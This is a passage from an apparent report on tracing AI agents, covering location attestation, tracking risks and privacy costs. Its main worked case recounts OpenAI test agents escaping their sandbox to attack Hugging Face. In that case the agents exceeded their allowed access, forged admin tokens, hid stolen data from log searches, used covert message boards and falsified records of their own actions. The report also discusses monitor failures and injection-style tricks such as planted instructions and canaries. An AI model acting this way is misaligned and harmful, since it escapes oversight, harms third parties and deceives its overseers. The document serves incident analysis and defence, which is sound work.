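Suppose the zone is a rectangle around Frankfurt. A machine is inside if it meets four conditions:

50.0° ≤ latitude ≤ 50.2° and 8.5° ≤ longitude ≤ 8.8°

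The proof then works roughly as follows:

1. The proving software turns the conditions into a set of equations, called a circuit. The boundary is public and the coordinates are secret.
2. It solves the equations with the real coordinates, encodes all the intermediate values, and commits to them with a Merkle tree, so that it can't change them later.
3. A hash determines which positions in the encoded data it must reveal. Random values mask the coordinates.
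4. The verifier checks the revealed positions. The encoding spreads any error across much of the data, so a false calculation is almost certain to fail.

The host puts a hash of the proof in the sealed value, and the verifier downloads the full proof and checks that it matches the hash. The draft uses a proof system called Plonky2, which needs no secret setup values that somebody could steal and use to forge proofs.

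On its own, the proof establishes very little, because anyone can look up coordinates in Frankfurt and prove that those coordinates are in the rectangle. It is evidence of location only if approved software took the coordinates from a real sensor, and the TPM's signature provides the evidence about the software. Krishnan and colleagues make the same point. They also warn that a mistake in the circuit can produce valid proofs of false statements, and they want an independent audit of the circuit before anyone uses it.

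They don't recommend these proofs for most servers, since a data center's address is rarely secret. The proofs are more useful for phones and small sites whose exact position could identify a person. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a related use for DCEA, in which a machine proves that its certificate comes from an approved set of cloud providers without revealing which one. For this to work, the providers would have to publish lists of their certificates or processors.

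### What a sealed reading leaves open

A TPM will sign a location reading even if it is false, which Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge as a fundamental limitation. Most satellite signals carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter near the receiver can imitate them. The European Galileo system now offers authenticated signals, which are harder to fake. The draft gives its lowest trust level to a single unauthenticated satellite reading. Its highest level requires authenticated signals, separate confirmation from a mobile network, and checks for sudden jumps in position.

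The TPM's signature also doesn't prove that the sensor and the server are in the same building. The draft links them by hashing the sensor's serial number with the TPM's key, but it relies on inventories and supply-chain checks for the sensor's integrity. When no sensor is available, the reference implementation can take the location from a configuration file. This is convenient for a demonstration, but the signature would still be valid if someone had entered the wrong city.

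A customer usually can't attach a satellite receiver to a rented cloud server, so Krishnan and colleagues expect the location to come from the provider's own statement about its region or zone. The freight company would then be trusting its provider again, although the statement would be signed. In slides for an IETF meeting, Krishnan and colleagues had dismissed ordinary region labels as offering no cryptographic assurance.

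Even with correct coordinates, determining which country's law applies requires an up-to-date map of jurisdictions, maintained by someone with the authority to do so. The draft leaves this for future work. Some rules also cover more than where a program runs. Since 2018, for example, India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India. A sealed location could show that the program handling the data was in India, but not that every copy of the data stayed there.

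The TPM measures the helper but not the agent. Krishnan and colleagues leave the link between the helper and each program to other drafts. Until those are finished, a passed check shows only that an approved helper is running in the zone. The evidence that the price agent is running beside it comes from the helper's own records and from the operating system, which identified the requesting process to the helper.

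### Choosing between the methods

Each method answers a slightly different question about location:

| | Timing replies | Provider attestation | Sealed sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a passed check shows | The holder of the signing key is within a certain distance of a landmark | The processor is in a named provider's records, sometimes with a region | A TPM with approved software signed this position |
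| Whom the verifier must trust | The landmarks, and whoever protects the key | The provider, the processor's maker and, for DCEA, the TPM's maker | The TPM's maker, and whoever installed the sensor |
| Hardware needed | Landmark servers; ideally a protected key | A suitable processor; for DCEA, also a TPM or vTPM | A TPM and a satellite receiver or mobile modem |
| How a false location can pass | A relay near the landmark has the key | The machine has moved, but the records haven't changed | Somebody fakes the signal or moves the sensor |

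Provider attestation is the most practical starting point for an agent on a rented machine. It needs no extra equipment, it can identify the virtual machine, and Google's version is already available. Its weakness is that the provider keeps the records.

Timing can help with that weakness. The price agent's runtime could create a signing key inside its confidential machine and put a hash of the public key in the Intel quote. A landmark in Frankfurt would check the quote and then time the replies signed with that key. Ordinary software can sign a short message in well under a millisecond, so the distance limit could be tight. A TPM would be much too slow. A vTPM needs 300 milliseconds for a quote, and in that time a signal in optical fibre could travel 30,000 km and back, so the limit would include every place on Earth.

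To pass both checks from the wrong country, the provider would have to extract an attestation key from its own hardware, use it to sign a false quote, and run a relay near the landmark. This is possible, but it takes deliberate fraud, since mislabeling a region in an inventory by mistake would not be enough.

Even then, the result covers one machine for a limited time. The sandbox in Brazil and the model in Sweden would need separate checks. The example machine in Google's guide is set to shut down for maintenance rather than move to another host. The freight company has to repeat the check whenever it restarts such a machine.

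## A worked case: how the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was traced

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in its supporting software. The earliest action investigators recovered dates from July 9, but neither company knew the agents were OpenAI's until July 20. Each company had part of the evidence, and stolen credentials that turned up in both investigations linked the two.

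### What Hugging Face knew on July 16

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to describe the attacker's behaviour. The system had carried out thousands of small actions from many short-lived sandboxes, and instructions had travelled through public web services. The runtime looked like one built for security research.

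Hugging Face could not identify the model or its owner. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and a downloadable model that had no safeguards. Only a hosted model would have left a log at a vendor. Neither possibility was quite right, because the model's vendor was running the agents itself in an internal test, so there was no outside customer to find.

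Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI identified itself publicly five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

On July 27, Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline. According to the summary quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's post *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

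Much of the evidence came from an internet-hosted code sandbox that Hugging Face did not own, where the agents had been running commands. Hugging Face obtained some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while stopping the intrusion. Its engineers matched the entries to shell commands and to answers submitted to an evaluation, then compared these actions with the logs from Hugging Face's own API and data-processing machines.

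The agents had split much of their code and data into pieces and encrypted it. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The engineers found the rest after reproducing the agents' encryption key. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the logs also contained long passages of the agents' commentary and benchmark code that resembled malware.

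Sorting through the evidence by hand would have taken too long, so Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would normally take days.

The total of 17,600 includes actions taken outside Hugging Face. noze counts 3,779 actions on July 9, when the agents were still leaving the test environment and setting up their channels. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions. Hugging Face says the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days of the four-and-a-half-day campaign.

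The total also covers only what the engineers could recover. Dubach similarly warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs Hugging Face reviewed does not prove that nothing left its systems.

### The container that belonged to somebody else

The code sandbox was a container on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had used it to host an application for CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and had left the application open to anyone on the internet. In a statement to Reuters that Willison reproduces, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the agents used this opening and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later amended its timeline to make the same point.

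From Hugging Face's side, the container looked like the source of the attack. An investigator who traced it would have reached Modal and then Modal's customer, who had failed to secure an application but had launched no agents. The agents were running in OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how they used the container as a relay to query other services, forward requests and publish results. The container served the same purpose as the sandbox in Brazil in the freight example, except that the deployer had not rented it.

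Hugging Face and OpenAI date the takeover of the container almost four and a half hours apart. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, commands were running there with full administrator rights from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI dates the first command to 08:30. The companies worked from different records, and some of OpenAI's have gaps, so the earlier time may well be right.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

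OpenAI had a warning almost two weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool detected a scan for open network services inside the research environment on June 27. Responders linked the scan to a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents must exploit known software flaws. They also saw that the agents were leaving messages for each other on an internal server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

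OpenAI had correctly traced the activity to an evaluation it controlled, but the agents carried on. On July 4 they overloaded the server, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

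OpenAI's list of key events has no further alert until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the disclosure, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face was investigating the attack and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but neither company knew that the two were connected.

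The alert on July 19 at 12:03 UTC concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual requests to the services that manage identities and permissions. Responders traced these to ExploitGym as well, and at 17:37 they began stopping the runs. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

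### The match on July 20

While investigating the alert, OpenAI's security team found an account at an outside storage company, which the report calls Organization 1. The agents had used a customer's leaked password to store files there. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems.

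Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had found two more matches, the hostname of OpenAI's internal server and the same Organization 1 account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) notes the irony that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility by asking for help with a clean-up.

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because two attackers can steal the same password. OpenAI says only that the credentials made a common incident "possible". The hostname is stronger evidence, because it belonged to a server OpenAI ran for its own research. The shared account shows that the two sets of files had passed through the same place. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three.

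This identified the deployer and the evaluation. Working out which agents had taken part and what each one had done took several more weeks.

### What one credential for many agents did to the record

From May onwards, the agents left notes for each other on a package store, a server from which they were supposed to download software. They did this using a credential that many of OpenAI's research workloads shared by design, so it did not identify which agent had written a given note.

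OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but this did not improve the server's record. According to Willison's timeline, by July 8 the agents had found a way to leave notes without logging in, so the server had no credential to record.

The only names on the new message board were ones the agents had made up. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. A second agent with the same task also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE, and it later directed much of the work. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned that it was an agent only on their third visit to OpenAI.

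Hugging Face's logs had a similar weakness. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and posted them to the board for others to use. OpenAI counts 14 such credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Hugging Face's records would therefore have listed the names of its own users, however many agents were sharing each account.

### How many agents took part

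Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research group that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied the period up to July 13. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report.

They worked from two sets of data. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and once reassembled they came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts with a text search for the board's location on the server.

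To link messages to transcripts, Wijk and colleagues looked through the transcripts for the action that had produced each message. They tested the coverage on 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

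They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

The first figure is more reliable than the second. The text search alone returned 1,196 transcripts, close to that figure. Deciding whether an agent had joined the attack meant interpreting transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some records of their own actions, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

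Other accounts give different numbers, mostly because they count different things.

| Number of agents | What it refers to | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| One | The attacker, as seen from Hugging Face | Hugging Face's timeline |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board | Wijk and colleagues |
| "Thousands" | Agents that used the message board | Axios |
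| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in these evaluations | Wijk and colleagues |

The figure of "thousands" comes from Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The article also reports more than 70,000 messages, so "thousands" is probably a loose version of the same finding.

On the first row, Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent that started from scratch in each short-lived environment and yet "rebuilt its tooling, recovered its channels, and continued", in an extract posted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Some of that persistence probably came from hundreds of agents reading one another's notes. From outside, Hugging Face could see what the attackers did but had little evidence of how many there were.

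A second group investigated the intrusion without any access to OpenAI. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* appeared on September 25. Three of its authors run a start-up called Parse, and on September 11 they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they found a series of links on a public link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. One chain contained a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another mentioned OpenAI's package store.

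Researchers scanned millions of the service's links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material from its own investigation, although it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

Swarm traces also puts the number of agents at 700. This adds little support to the earlier count, because the links hold pieces of code and one agent could have produced hundreds of them. The number probably comes from the METR investigation. The paper's evidence is more useful for showing what the agents tried to do, and it doesn't depend on records that OpenAI selected.

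### Which tracing methods would have helped

None of these investigations compared tracing methods, so the judgements below are inferences from the published timelines. They concern Hugging Face's search for the agents' owner, which ended on July 20.

| Method | Would it have shortened the search? | Did OpenAI have to notice first? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching vendors' logs for a canary | Probably, by several days | No, but it had to include internal tests in the search |
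| Comparing hostnames and accounts with AI companies | Probably, by up to three days | No |
| Signed web requests | No, because the agents could simply leave requests unsigned | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | No, they would have led to the owner of the open application | No |
| Checking the container's location | No, the container was not where the agents ran | No |
| A separate credential for each agent | Not much, but it would have made the later count easier | Yes |
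| Tamper-evident logs | No, but they would have made the later evidence more reliable | Yes |
| Monitoring the models' reasoning | Possibly, by stopping the attack before it reached Hugging Face | This is how OpenAI would have noticed |

A canary search looks like the best of these. The agents were looking for benchmark data, so Hugging Face could have planted a distinctive string in a private benchmark dataset. OpenAI's records were evidently searchable, since a single text search picked out about 1,200 transcripts from tens of thousands of runs. The main obstacle is that a vendor may search only its customers' sessions, which would miss these agents because they had no customer.

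Hugging Face would have had to plant the string before July 13, when it shut the agents out. After that date, it could have used the credentials stolen from it instead. These were probably long random strings, and a company can safely share credentials it has revoked. If Hugging Face had sent them to the large model vendors on July 14, OpenAI might have found them in its transcripts before the public disclosure. The match on July 20 came from much the same kind of search, carried out by accident. Such a search could still have missed any credential that the agents handled only in encrypted form.

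Comparing findings would have taken even less effort. Hugging Face's investigators found the hostname of OpenAI's server at some point before the match. If they already had it on July 17, when OpenAI contacted them about its own data, one question about that hostname could have ended the search the same day.

The network addresses were another clue. Wijk and colleagues report that on July 10, Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. Those requests led much closer to the agents than the container on Modal did. But OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so an engineer who saw its address in the logs might reasonably have ignored it.

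Giving each agent its own credentials would mainly have helped OpenAI. If the server had required a login, OpenAI's investigators could have seen which agent wrote each note without searching transcripts. Hugging Face would have gained nothing directly, because the agents used other people's credentials there. On July 13, the agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its access tokens, then made themselves an administrator token that the store accepted. From then on, only credentials issued and checked by a separate system would have been reliable.

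OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look for. An alert also has to lead to action. On June 27 the responders had an alert and the right evaluation, and a more precise identifier would not have changed their advice. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

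## Security risks created by the tracking

The agents that broke into Hugging Face also stole the key that an OpenAI server used to sign access tokens, and gave themselves administrator access. Tracking adds similar targets. An intruder can attack the freight company's identity server, the monitor on each machine or the list of agents, and any of these can also fail without an attack.

### Stolen signing keys

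A certificate's signature shows only that someone used the issuer's private key. An intruder who copies that key from the freight company's identity server can therefore create a certificate for "price-agent/run-17" on any computer, without going through any of the checks normally made at launch. A service that accepts the forged certificate will log run-17 as the caller.

The identity server has no record of issuing the forged certificate, so an engineer can find it by comparing the certificates that services accepted with the server's records. This works only if the services log each certificate's serial number and the intruder hasn't altered those records.

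Microsoft suffered a theft of this kind in 2023. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge access tokens for email accounts. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens meant it also worked for companies and governments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that the group had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

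Microsoft had created the key in 2016. The company used to replace such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, so the old key still worked in 2023. When the panel reported, Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a detailed email log that came only with a more expensive licence.

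Short-lived keys are the usual safeguard, but the issuer's key has to be short-lived too, because anyone who steals it can keep making new certificates until it expires. SPIRE's signing keys last 24 hours by default. Frequent replacement creates more chances for failure, because every service needs the new public key before the server starts signing with the new key, and a service that misses the update will reject genuine agents.

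An intruder may still be able to use a key stored in a security chip, so companies also have one engineer request a registration entry and another approve it. This delays launches, and nobody could review every entry at a company that starts hundreds of agents a day. As a compromise, people can approve the rules for each type of agent, and software can create the entries for individual runs.

### Monitoring software with deep access

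A monitor that records every process on a machine usually needs administrator rights, and some monitors run inside the kernel. An intruder who took over a tool like AgentSight could read the prompts and replies of the agents it monitors, including any passwords in them. A programming mistake in a monitor that runs inside the kernel can also crash the whole machine.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, a monitor that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. The update was a small file describing new signs of attack. It made Falcon look for a 21st input value in a list of 20, so Falcon read memory past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Many would not restart normally until someone deleted the file by hand. Delta Air Lines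 cancelled about 7,000 flights.

The kernel checks eBPF programs, which makes such crashes less likely, but the checker can have flaws. In 2023, Google researchers found a flaw that could let a program read and change the kernel's memory and escape from its container. Some eBPF monitors, such as Tetragon, can also kill a process that breaks a rule, so one badly written rule could stop every agent in a fleet.

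A read-only sensor avoids that danger, but it can only report an attack, not stop it. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking service for AI chips, installs a program on each machine. Nvidia describes this program as read-only, meaning that it collects data about the machine without changing its configuration. Customers can inspect the source code, but they have to check each update because the description applies only to the current version.

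Trying an update on a few machines first would have contained CrowdStrike's mistake, but it delays the newest detection rules on the other machines. The deployer must also decide what agents should do when their monitor fails. If the agents keep working, their actions go unrecorded, and if they stop, a fault in the monitor causes an outage.

### A central list of agents

A list of agents helps a company find an agent's owner quickly. It would also save an intruder much of the work of exploring the company's systems.

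| Entry in the list | How an intruder could use it |
|---|---|
| The agent's owner | Send that person a convincing request for approval |
| Tools and permissions | Choose the agent that can reach the most valuable data |
| Websites and mailboxes the agent reads | Plant instructions where the agent will find them |
| Machine and region | Pick the right machine to attack |
| Date of last use | Take over an agent that nobody is watching |

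An intruder who can change the list is even more dangerous. If the identity server uses the list, the intruder can get a genuine certificate for a hostile agent just by adding an entry.

The risk is greatest when one company also stores the agents' credentials. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, so the tokens let the attackers copy customer data without a password. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

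Lists of chips would also help thieves. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central US registry of AI chips' serial numbers and owners, which would help officials notice conflicting reports. A smuggler with a copy could put valid serial numbers on fake servers, as prosecutors say the men linked to Super Micro did. To guard against forged labels, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a chip prove its identity cryptographically while switched on, but this takes inspectors more time and money than reading a sticker. Fleet Intelligence already lets customers view their chips by location on an Nvidia-hosted portal, so a stolen login could show an intruder where a company's chips are and how heavily it uses them.

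The freight company could limit what one break-in reveals by keeping records of each agent's owner, permissions and location in separate systems with different administrators, linked only by a random number. This would make incidents harder to investigate, because an engineer would need access to all three systems before the relevant logs expire.

### The dispute over remote control of chips

Location checks on AI chips have also raised the fear that a government able to find a chip could switch it off. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a system). According to China Daily (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and US experts who had reportedly said that the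 technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The experts' reported claim suggests that such controls are possible, but it does not show that the H20 had them.

The worry had some basis, because some American proposals combined tracking chips with disabling them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that reliable location checks could help deactivate chips that end up in countries under export controls.

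Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post from August 2025, denies that the company's chips have backdoors and argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who gained access to it could disable the chips. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the encrypted messages. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia distinguishes built-in controls from optional software that the owner controls, like the feature that locates a lost phone.

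Supporters of location checks reply that locating a chip doesn't require the ability to disable it. O'Gara and colleagues treat location checks as separate from offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. The Center for AI Safety adds that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so reporting location would need little technical change. CSIS notes that the draft Chip Security Act bans any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip's functions "without due process". The draft also postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

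The reply is correct about the check itself, because signing a number doesn't let anyone turn the chip off. The firmware is a harder problem. Avellar and Grunewald expect manufacturers to add location checks through a firmware update, and a later update could add other functions. Manufacturers can already update firmware, so rejecting location checks would not remove this risk. But a Chinese buyer has good reason to worry about a foreign company's closed firmware, whatever the company currently intends. The words "without due process" also leave room for a law that allows shutdown after a hearing.

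In December 2025, Nvidia presented its monitoring software as an opt-in service that could not alter a chip's settings. Nvidia has since decided to require the software for neoclouds outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the wider overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The new requirement does not create a kill switch, but Nvidia can no longer answer these companies' concerns by saying that the software is optional.

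Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If the chip itself had to enforce the licence, the bill would require the power to disable chips, which a location check does not need.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check location without adding anything to the chip. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A chip already smuggled abroad would be hard to return in time. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data center much, because technicians already replace faulty ones, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 GPUs. However, the offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake, and the checks would cover only a sample of chips.

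### Blaming the wrong deployer

Tracing can also lead to someone who didn't launch the agents, such as the owner of a stolen API key or the Modal customer whose container the agents used to attack Hugging Face.

Some attackers plant false evidence. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the malware file matched earlier malware from hackers linked to North Korea, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had copied that part to mislead investigators. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

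An attacker could similarly misuse canaries, the signals that help a vendor find an agent's session. Suppose the attacker's agent is flooding the carrier's booking site and receives the reference number on the error page. The attacker copies the number to a web page that the freight company's price agent is about to read. If the price agent reads it during the search window, the vendor will find the number in the freight company's session.

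Comparing the session with the carrier's log would expose the trick, but this takes longer than searching for a number.

If the vendor automatically suspends every matching account, the attacker can easily shut down a competitor. If a software firm uses one key for hundreds of clients, suspending that key stops all those clients' agents.

Human review before suspension is the obvious safeguard, but its main drawback is delay. Reading the 150 innocent sessions from the earlier canary example would take 12.5 hours at five minutes each, and a real attack could continue during that time. Reviewers also sometimes let dangerous runs continue, as when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation whose agents later attacked Hugging Face.

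A vendor can limit the harm done while somebody reads the logs by slowing matching accounts down. For the price agent, an hour of slow replies would probably be a nuisance, whereas a suspension could leave the freight company without current rates. But a slowed hacking agent can still do damage, so a vendor may reasonably pause an account at once when the evidence is strong and the possible harm is severe.

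A wrongly suspended customer also needs a way to appeal, which is difficult without knowing the evidence. If the vendor reveals the canary during the search, a guilty customer learns which signal to filter out. The vendor can avoid this by waiting until the search is over, since the next search will use different canaries, but an innocent customer's agents may stay offline until then.

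## Privacy costs and ways to reduce them

Tracing also affects people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. A log detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did also contains information about the agent's user, and often about the people whose messages the agent read.

### What one record reveals

Suppose the freight company gives Ana Keller a second agent, which can read and send her email. One Sunday night she asks it about a missing confirmation. In this example, the record of that run identifies more than 340 people.

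| Field | Content | Whom it identifies | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | mail-agent/run-34 | Ana, through the launch record | Which agent she used |
| User | Ana Keller | Ana | Her name |
| Start time | Sunday, November 15, 22:47 | Ana | She works late at weekends |
| Source address | A home connection in Hamburg | Ana | She was probably at home |
| Prompt | "Why hasn't Diego confirmed? I can't lose another customer after my warning." | Ana, Diego | Ana is in trouble at work |
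| Mailbox search | "Diego Rojas" | Diego | He deals with the company |
| Search result | Diego's email: he is having heart surgery, and Marta Soto is covering for him | Diego, Marta | Diego's health |
| File opened | A contact list | 340 customers | Their names and phone numbers |
| Model's reply | "Diego will probably be away until January. Write to Marta." | Diego, Marta | A guess about Diego's recovery |
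| Message sent | An email to Marta | Marta | What Ana asked her |
| Machine | worker-3, Frankfurt | Nobody by itself | Where the runtime ran |

Diego and Marta never agreed to deal with an agent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned on December 4, in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), that people who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know it may read their messages. EU law gives extra protection to health data like Diego's. If Ana deletes his email, copies may remain in the runtime's log and at the model vendor, which received the text in a model call.

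The model's reply adds something Diego never wrote, a wrong guess about his health. The guess will still be in the log if he returns in December. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, warns that agents can quickly infer new personal information and that false details can spread as agents share them.

A year of start times would show Ana's working hours, holidays and probably her sick days, though a single one reveals little. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), uses the word "hyper-surveillance" for logs that record more about users than privacy and security require. It also points out that when one model serves several purposes, its log combines personal data from all of them. The vendor could then hold records of Ana's sales work, expenses and holiday requests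 under one account.

Personal information can be hard to remove from logs after they are recorded. Chocron and colleagues tested their hacking agent only on practice websites, yet some of its raw logs contained personal information that they could not anonymise without distorting the data, so they withheld all of that dataset's conversation logs. They released the metadata, the outcomes and the detectors' output, which are enough to reproduce every published figure. This suggests that a log can often stay useful without its text.

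### Identifiers that join up a person's activities

Suppose Ana also has a personal assistant agent that shows the same identifier to every service. In one month it orders medicine from a pharmacy, compares divorce lawyers on a website and books a flight. The agent gives Ana's name to the airline but not to the lawyers' site. If the companies pool their logs or sell them to the same data broker, anyone with the combined logs can use the identifier to connect Ana's name to the medicine order and the search for a divorce lawyer. This property, called linkability, is also why investigators want common identifiers.

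An agent can avoid this by showing each service a different identifier, for example:

identifier for a service = H(agent's secret key, service's name)

H is a hash function. The pharmacy sees the same identifier at every visit, so it can recognise the agent and block it if necessary. Without the secret key, nobody can match the pharmacy's identifier to the airline's. A stricter option is to use a new random identifier for every task.

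| Identifier | What services can link | What it leaves for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Everything the agent does at any service | The agent's whole history, from the services' logs alone |
| One per service | Repeat visits to that service | One service's history; matching it to another's requires the deployer's key |
| One per task | Different services used in the same task | One task; connecting it to Ana or to other tasks requires the launch record |

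Even an identifier used for only one task can link a person's activity across services. If Ana's assistant books a flight and a clinic appointment in the same task, the airline and the clinic can use the identifier to match their records. A new identifier for each service within each task would prevent this, but then a site could not tell that an agent causing trouble today had also visited yesterday.

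Unless the agent has a permanent identifier, the investigator depends on the deployer's records, which a dishonest deployer can destroy. A permanent identifier is reasonable for the price agent because it mostly reveals a company's interest in shipping rates. For a personal assistant, one identifier per service seems the best default, since a site can still block an agent that misbehaves. Neither choice hides much if the agent logs in with Ana's email address, pays with her card or always connects from her home.

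### Searches of a vendor's logs

The canary method, in which a vendor searches its logs for signals planted in an agent's path, needs no lasting identifier, so ordinary deployers don't have to register or keep revealing who they are. The authority that requests a search sees nothing from sessions that don't match.

The vendor's software still has to examine every session that was active at the time. With semantic canaries, this means judging what strangers wrote. To find an angry caller, for instance, the software scores the mood of everyone who had a session then. Some innocent people's sessions will match, and the vendor may pass them to the authority for further investigation.

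An authority could also use a search to find a person instead of an agent, because any long, unique passage can serve as a canary. Suppose a journalist pastes a leaked ministry memo into a hosted model. The police could submit a sentence from the memo as a canary and learn which account had used it. They would need to know roughly when the journalist pasted it, or have permission to run many searches, but each request would look like a genuine search for an agent.

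Chocron and colleagues want vendors to limit requests, keep records for audit and require a legitimate basis for each search. They also want each match to be reviewed by the vendor's abuse team or through a legal process before anyone acts on it. Limits on requests would make it harder to search for the journalist day after day. The other safeguards depend on who grants the authorisation, because a court in one country may approve a search that a court elsewhere would regard as persecution. An audit also achieves little if only the vendor and the authority see it.

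A vendor could prevent the search for the memo by generating the random string itself and giving it to the authority to plant. A newly generated string can't already be in a leaked document. But the authority could then no longer search for text that was in place before the incident, such as stolen credentials. Searching for those might have helped Hugging Face find OpenAI sooner.

### Accountability and anonymous use

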